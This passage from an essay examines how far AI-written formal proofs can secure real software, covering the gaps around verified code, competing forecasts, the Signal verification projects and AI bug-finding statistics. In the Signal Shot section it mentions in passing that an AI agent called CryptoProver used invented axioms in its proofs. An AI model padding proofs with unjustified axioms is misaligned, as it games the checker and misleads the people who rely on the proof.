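A correct proof may describe a program slightly different from the one that runs. For example, FlashProve doesn't guarantee that its Lean version matches the running code. It includes two programs for checking its certificates. One is slow and has a Lean proof. The other, which customers would use in practice, is fast C++ without a proof. Help Net Security reports that the two agreed on every test certificate, but testing doesn't prove that they always agree.

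The program that produces the certificates has no formal proof either. This matters more for secrecy than for detecting fraud, because a sound checker rejects a false certificate whoever made it. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that the time needed to produce a certificate might reveal something about the model's private weights, a risk the developers did not address in this version.

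FlashProve also certifies a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers and always picks the highest-scoring next token. Commercial services usually use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently, and often choose tokens partly at random. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that none of 192 replies the same model had produced in floating point matched the whole-number version's top choice at every position. A company could therefore run the model it advertised and still be unable to certify its ordinary replies under the strict rule.

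Most proofs don't model the ways hardware can leak secrets. To limit leaks through timing, Cryspen's tools reject Rust code that branches on a secret value, divides it or uses it to choose a memory address. *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*, a set of slides for the OpenSSL Conference, reports that this check exposed KyberSlash, a flaw in which several implementations of Kyber, the scheme behind ML-KEM, divided secret numbers. But according to the slides, the check covers only the source code. A compiler can add branches, and the processor can leak information through its internal workings. Cryspen does not claim to have proved that the compiled program is free of such leaks. A full proof would need an accurate model of the processor's timing, and manufacturers rarely publish enough detail to build one.

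### How much is left to defend

The same pattern appeared well before AI wrote proofs. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three verified systems in which several computers cooperate over a network. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols. Eleven were in the code connecting the verified part to the operating system and the network, three in specifications, and two in the verification tools.

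One reading of these cases is that specifying a program's environment is as hard as specifying the program. A complete specification would have to cover duplicated network messages, false file headers, old processors and the timing of division. Engineers often don't learn that an assumption matters until it fails. The other reading is that verification removes bugs where people apply it and leaves them less to defend.

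The second reading becomes true by definition if people dismiss every bug as outside the verified part, because then no bug can count against verification. A fair test gives verified and ordinary software the same scrutiny and compares all the bugs. A 2011 study of C compilers came close to this by checking whether they translated randomly generated programs correctly, and it reported more than 325 bugs. In CompCert, as kirancodes recalls, it found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimization passes. Other compilers had many bugs in their optimizers, so the proof made a real difference for CompCert.

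Bhargavan's figures for HACL*, an older verified library used in Firefox and Linux, show how little code can be left unverified. Its developers generate about 135,000 lines of C and assembly from verified code and add 1,800 lines of unverified support code. In nine years they found mistakes in the specifications twice. Users found bugs in the support code more often, though it is little more than 1% of the total. The support code is short enough for a reviewer to read carefully, but attackers can also concentrate on it.

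The environment is also easier to specify than most applications in that many programs share it. The 3,000 pay rates of the French railway were useful to one employer, but a good model of a processor serves everyone who proves something about code that runs on it, and repairing Lean's runtime protects every Lean program. Engineers can also remove some assumptions. For example, the proofs for xv6 and the 123 libraries don't depend on the compiler.

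This makes the first reading too strong for compilers, runtimes and the basic behaviour of processors, where a shared model can improve over time. It is more convincing for timing and for input from outsiders, because nobody can be sure they have listed every possibility. A proof can still be useful there. lean-zip's theorem held for every file it covered, and an ordinary check on file size would have kept an attacker from reaching the two remaining bugs through a ZIP archive.

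## What each argument predicts, and what is in use

Both arguments explain why people had verified so little software by 2025, so that scarcity doesn't favour either one. They differ on what should happen as proofs take less work to produce. By late 2026, that work has fallen far enough to start comparing their predictions with what has happened.

### Where the predictions differ

On either argument, encryption routines should get proofs early and browsers late. An encryption routine is short and has an exact specification, while a browser is enormous and nobody can say precisely what it should do. The arguments disagree about software that is easy in one respect and hard in the other:

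| | Easy to specify | Hard to specify |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Encryption routine: early on both arguments | Program that ranks patients on a hospital waiting list: early if proof is the obstacle, late if specification is |
| Large | Compiler such as GCC: late if proof is the obstacle, early if specification is | Web browser: late on both arguments |

The waiting-list program might have only a few hundred lines, and a mistake in it could lead to deaths. If the obstacle is the labour of writing proofs, hospitals should start wanting proofs that such programs are correct once they cost a few hundred dollars. If the obstacle is specification, a hospital would first have to decide how to weigh a patient's pain against the months they have already waited, and its doctors may never agree on how to do that.

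Nearly all the deep proofs so far concern cryptography, small kernels, compilers and access control. Both arguments predict this, so the list will not be evidence for one over the other until it includes something like GCC or the waiting-list program.

The arguments also differ on whether the list will keep growing. If proof is the obstacle, more programs should join the list each time proof gets easier. If specification is the obstacle, the number of fully verified programs should level off once engineers run out of software with clean specifications, even if proof becomes almost effortless. Neither argument predicts that partial guarantees, such as never crashing, will level off. Ten thousand libraries with no-crash proofs would be consistent with both, so anyone tracking the numbers should count full and partial guarantees separately.

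The division of human time looks like an obvious test, but it can mislead. The seL4 team spent about 4 person-months on its abstract specification and thought that a similar kernel would need 6 person-years, or 72 person-months, of proof. Specification would then take

4 / (4 + 72), or about 5% of the time

If AI makes the proof twenty times cheaper and changes nothing else, the share becomes

4 / (4 + 3.6), or about 53%

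Specification now takes most of the time, though it is no harder than before, so the amount of time it takes is better evidence than its share of the total. If specifying a stock-control system took ten times as long as specifying a kernel of the same length, even with AI drafting the formulas, that would support the specification argument.

Bugs in verified systems provide another test. If proof is the obstacle, most faults should be in code that was too expensive to verify, and they should disappear as proofs cover more of it. If specification is the obstacle, faults in the specifications should remain. Kobeissi and the 2017 study of distributed systems found 29 faults in total, 20 of them in unverified code. That fits the first argument better, but the systems were cryptographic libraries and network protocols, which are among the easiest software to specify. Specifications for such software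 can still be wrong. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* mentions a 2024 paper that found 10 specification bugs in real libraries, including one of AWS's encryption libraries.

Finally, the proof-cost argument predicts that better provers will bring more verified code, though not always in proportion. With ten times the proving capacity, engineers could verify ten times as many programs of a given size. But if the quadratic model holds, the longest program they could verify would be only about three times as long. Slow growth in the size of the largest verified program would therefore not refute the argument. It would weaken the argument more if proofs came to take almost no effort and the number of full verifications still didn't grow.

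### Two forecasts

Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that formal verification would probably go mainstream in the foreseeable future. At the time, an expert still had to guide the AI, and Kleppmann guessed that only a few hundred people in the world could write the proofs. He expected full automation within a few years, after which the main obstacle would be persuading people that verification had become practical.

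Kleppmann's forecast depends on demand for proofs as well as their price. AI writes a lot of code that people would have to review without a proof, and he would rather have a proof than a human review. If he is right, a program's owner should compare the price of a proof with the combined cost of bugs and code review, which makes proof worthwhile for more programs. But a proof replaces only the part of the review that its specification covers.

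In an essay based on a talk from late 2024, Galois predicts that engineers will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck. Even the first part has not happened yet, since GCC is still unverified. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents working in parallel translated the verified compiler CompCert into Lean in six weeks, whereas the original took six person-years. But the agents had a finished specification and proof to follow, so the result does not show how fast AI can verify a new compiler.

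Both forecasts predict that verification will become routine for cryptography, compilers and microkernels, so if this happens, it won't yet show whether Galois is right about the stall.

### How large a program can people verify?

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* forecasts that AI will speed up verification by 3 to 10 times over the next few years, unless someone makes a major effort to do better, and concludes that projects should stay well below 500,000 lines.

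The range is a judgement based on mixed evidence. In competition mathematics, the essay found speed-ups of roughly 100 times. An AI solved one olympiad problem in 19 seconds, for which people get 90 minutes. Ordinary programming had gained much less. One study found that AI made programmers 56% faster, while another found that it made them 19% slower. The essay placed verification between the two fields because real projects have messy code and ambiguous specifications.

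The xv6 project suggests that this was too cautious. Using the essay's own formula, with seL4 at 10,000 lines and 20 person-years, verifying xv6's 6,657 lines without AI should take

20 × (6,657 / 10,000)² ≈ 8.9 person-years

Kaashoek and Zeldovich needed about 0.56, which is 16 times less. *The Prover Is the Judge* reports a 20- to 40-fold saving, though in cost rather than time and for different software. These are only two projects, both run by experts, but both savings exceed the top of a range that was meant to hold for years.

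The essay suggests several widely used programs as targets. The table applies its formula to four of them and to Linux, in person-years:

| Program | Lines | No AI | 10 times faster | 16 times faster | 40 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker, which runs virtual machines for AWS | 50,000 | 500 | 50 | 31 | 13 |
| zlib | 55,000 | 600 | 60 | 38 | 15 |
| libcurl, which transfers files over the internet | 149,000 | 4,400 | 440 | 280 | 110 |
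| SQLite | 156,000 | 4,900 | 490 | 300 | 120 |
| Linux | 40 million | 320 million | 32 million | 20 million | 8 million |

The essay's upper limit on effort is 7,500 person-years, the 2008 estimate for developing Linux. Within that limit, the tenfold speed-up the essay assumes would let people verify a program of 610,000 lines. A 16-fold speed-up raises this to about 775,000 lines, and a 40-fold speed-up to about 1.2 million. The assumed speed-up was too low, but correcting it at most doubles the size of program that people can verify, and Linux is still too large.

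The table has the same weaknesses as the quadratic model it is based on. Its figure for zlib looks high, since Claude verified lean-zip, a new compression library, with little human guidance. However, lean-zip's theorems covered much less than seL4's do. If large programs divide well into modules, the figures for SQLite and libcurl are also far too high.

Some technical barriers have also been overcome sooner than the essay suggested. It said AI was unlikely to help much with programs that do several things at once, and noted that the multicore version of seL4 had no proof, but the xv6 proof covers multiple cores.

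### Signal as a test case

Two projects have set out to verify the Signal messaging protocol together with the code that implements it. One is Signal Shot, a public effort using Lean that Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO announced in April 2026. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, the protocol protects the messages of more than 100 million people.

The physicist Max Tegmark and the foundation set out the plan that month. One group of volunteers would prove that the protocol's design is secure against a mathematically defined attacker, and another would use Aeneas to translate Signal's Rust functions into Lean and prove that each computes the right result (Tegmark, 2026, *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*).

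Somebody then has to connect the two. A proof about the design might treat "derive a new key" as a single abstract step, while a proof about the code shows that a function turns certain bytes into others. Until someone proves that the function performs the abstract step, the proof about the design doesn't establish that the app is secure. The volunteers would deal with how the app manages whole conversations and combines its protocols only after that.

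In Signal Shot, people write the specifications, and AI agents can write the proofs. Lean checks that the proofs are correct, and people check that they are readable and easy to maintain. The project's website lists functions with their specifications and proofs, and flags every axiom and every gap left in a proof. This should help expose invented axioms like those CryptoProver's agent used. In April the organizers were still asking for help with both specifications and proofs, and listed collaborators including people from Microsoft, Google, Stanford, Galois and Cryspen. *Software Verification in Lean* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes the project as a challenge to the whole community.

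In November, Google DeepMind announced that it had completed a large part of this task in four weeks. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that AI agents verified the protocol's core protections down to individual machine instructions.

Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that people first set the project's scope and wrote instructions for the agents. The agents then defined in Lean how an Arm processor and a Linux process behave, and worked with the researchers to draft specifications of Signal's cryptography. About 1.2 million lines of Lean deal with the reasoning behind the protocol, and another 5.3 million show that the compiled program follows it. The agents picked out 1% of the total for people to review.

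Chaudhuri and colleagues also tested whether their specifications could detect a fault, which a vacuous specification could not do. They report that they put two previously repaired bugs back into a copy of the code, and that the agents proved the result insecure in both cases.

The agents verified a small program built around Signal's library, not the whole app, and it handles only one-to-one conversations, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). According to Libnanews' *Signal*, the proof also assumes that the low-level cryptography works. CryptoProver's proof of curve25519-dalek, which Signal uses, might fill part of that gap. But it covers Rust code, while DeepMind's covers Arm instructions, so somebody would have to connect the two proofs.

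Tom's Hardware quotes the researchers as saying that most of their effort went into specifications, and that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove." Making proofs easier would increase specification's share of the effort even if specifications were no harder to write, so these remarks are not strong support for the specification argument. The project's length is better evidence. All of the work, including the specifications, took four weeks, so specification was not a serious obstacle for Signal.

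But Signal was a favourable case. Its designers had published detailed descriptions of the protocol, and Bhargavan explains that Cryspen helped design its latest version from the start. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that this kind of earlier verification made DeepMind's work faster. A stock-control system would have no such earlier work to build on. Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the DeepMind researchers, says the method is still a long way from working for all the world's software, according to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption*.

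### Verification companies and their products

Large technology companies already use verified code in important places. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* reports that Microsoft had deployed SymCrypt's Rust code for ML-KEM and SHA-3, a standard way of computing a file's fingerprint, before the researchers verified it. They found minor flaws during verification. They also verified newer code that is generally faster than its C equivalent, though they don't claim it is ready for production. AWS has used Lean to verify Cedar, which decides which users may do what. All of this software is small and easy to specify.

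*Why Lean?* lists Axiom, Harmonic, Logical Intelligence, Math Inc and Mistral as AI startups that use Lean. Their best-known results are benchmark scores. Logical Intelligence (2026) announced in May that its agent Aleph had solved 94% of VeriSoftBench, a set of problems from real software verification, compared with 69% for Harmonic's Aristotle and 65% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Aleph had also solved 668 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, which is based on a university mathematics competition. The best provers had solved less than 2% of them the previous summer.

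These scores support the prediction that the price of proof will fall, but they are weaker evidence that customers will buy proofs. PutnamBench, for instance, gives the prover a finished formal statement, which most software owners lack. Better evidence of demand would be customers outside cryptography and finance who pay to verify one program and then pay to verify another. If most of their money went to consultants who help them decide what their software should do, that would support the specification argument.

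### Why verified code goes unused

TLS is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. Researchers spent ten years developing miTLS, a verified implementation, but few people use it. OpenSSL, which has no such proof, remains far more popular. Neither argument can explain why so few people use miTLS, because it already had both a specification and a proof.

One obstacle, according to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, is that programs call miTLS in a completely different way from how they call OpenSSL. To switch, a company would have to rewrite and retest every program that makes encrypted connections, and its customers would notice no difference unless something went wrong.

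Other verified software has had similar problems. CompCert can produce slower programs than ordinary compilers because it lacks some of their aggressive optimizations, which nobody has verified. Firefox's developers had to work with verified code from HACL* whose variable names, layout and comments didn't match their own. Operators of power stations and water systems can be reluctant to install even urgent security patches, so they are very unlikely to adopt a new library.

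AI could remove much of this problem by making it affordable to verify the software people already use. miTLS was a new program, while the recent proofs of SymCrypt, curve25519-dalek and Signal's library cover existing code, so nobody has to install anything to benefit. But each proof applies only to the verified version. Either the maintainers have to update the proof whenever they change the code, or an outside group has to verify each release.

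Banks and governments still depend on old business software written in COBOL, a programming language from 1959 that has a different version for each vendor. Proving anything about a COBOL program requires an exact definition of what the language means. Researchers attempted one in the 1990s, but it covered only 40% of COBOL. DeepMind's agents wrote a comparable definition for Arm processors as one step in a four-week project, so AI could probably help with COBOL too. A bank would still have to check that the definition matches its own compiler.

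### Who pays for shared libraries?

A proof can benefit many companies even if none of them would pay for it. Suppose a proof of a popular library costs $2 million and would save each of 10,000 companies $1,000. The total saving of $10 million exceeds the cost, but no single company will spend $2 million to save $1,000, and each would prefer to wait for someone else to pay.

AI can solve this problem if it makes the proof cheap enough. At $500, any one of the 10,000 companies would gain by paying for it alone. CryptoProver's proof of curve25519-dalek cost $467, but that figure excludes the time of the experts who wrote the public contracts. If a library needs three weeks of a specialist's time, the price is again far above $1,000, and the companies have to organize to pay for it together or find a donor.

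So far, AI companies have often been the donors. DeepMind charged Signal nothing and, according to UA.News, did not disclose what the work cost. The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend up to billions of dollars on resilience to AI risks, some of which could go to verification. But donations suit demonstrations better than maintenance, because a donor gets attention for the first proof of a famous library and very little for repairing that proof after a minor update.

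### Finding and patching bugs instead

Owners can also use AI to find bugs and repair them without proving anything. This has spread faster than verification. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the vulnerabilities that its Claude models have found in open-source software. On 2 November 2026 the figures were:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude reported a possible vulnerability | 37,966 |
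| An outside security firm reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirmed it | 6,009 |
| The maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| The maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| The maintainers released a patch | 629 |

The reports went to 680 projects, and maintainers had patched about 12% of what they received. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without outside review, so some may be false alarms. Patches also lag behind reports. Still, Anthropic says that human review limits how many vulnerabilities it can disclose, so finding them is no longer the slow part.

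Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that defenders should prove that whole classes of bug are absent, because attackers need only one good bug while defenders have to find them all. Galois finds it terrifying that Mozilla, with help from Claude Mythos and other models, fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in a single month, more than in the previous 15 months combined.

The backlog by itself is weak support for this conclusion, because verifying a program still requires fixing its bugs. Nobody can prove that a program is free of memory errors while it still contains one. If Anthropic had tried to verify all 680 projects, the maintainers would have received many of the same reports and been just as short of time. Firefox's 423 repairs also show that a well-staffed project can keep up for at least a month.

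However, proof could make some patches easier to accept. Suppose a patch comes with a machine-checked proof that it removes a crash and leaves the program's output unchanged on every input that worked before. The maintainer still has to read the theorem, but has much less reason to worry that the patch has broken something.

A better argument for proof concerns the bugs that remain after patching. If a program has 100 vulnerabilities and the defender patches the 90 that its model finds, ten remain. The program is safe from an attacker whose model misses the same ten. But if the attacker's model has an independent 90% chance of finding each of them, the chance that it finds none is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Two copies of the same model probably miss many of the same bugs, which helps a defender who searches first. But an attacker can wait for a better model, and in Anthropic's test of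 21 logic bugs, newer models found many more than older ones. A valid proof still holds for the same version of the program when a better model arrives.

Firefox could provide a test of whether patching is enough. If successive generations of models find fewer new security bugs in it, it may be. If each new model finds hundreds more in code that has hardly changed, Galois has a much stronger case.

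The opposing argument is that whatever reduces the work of proof also reduces the work of testing, so proof gains no advantage. This is only partly true for random testing, which can miss rare faults, whereas a proof must cover every input. If a fault affects one input in 2^64, a machine that tries a million random inputs per second would need about 585,000 years, on average, to find it. A thousand such machines would need about 585 years.

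But an AI model can read the code, identify a calculation that might fail and construct the rare input that breaks it, rather than testing at random. It can also look for faults that can remain in software proven not to crash. Anthropic's published findings include two that Claude recognized as faults without needing a formal specification. One let people bypass the login of Rocket.Chat, a workplace messaging program, and gain an administrator's powers. The other let anyone read the database of Ghost, a publishing system, without logging in.

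Bug-finding therefore reaches much more software. Anthropic has reported vulnerabilities in 680 projects, while its no-crash proofs cover 123 libraries, and a maintainer can install a patch without learning about proof. Verification is more attractive for code that changes slowly and that attackers will keep studying for years. Firecracker is a good candidate because it keeps AWS customers' programs apart and has only about 50,000 lines of code. Its developers chose Rust for safety, but Claude still found a way to make it write outside its permitted memory.
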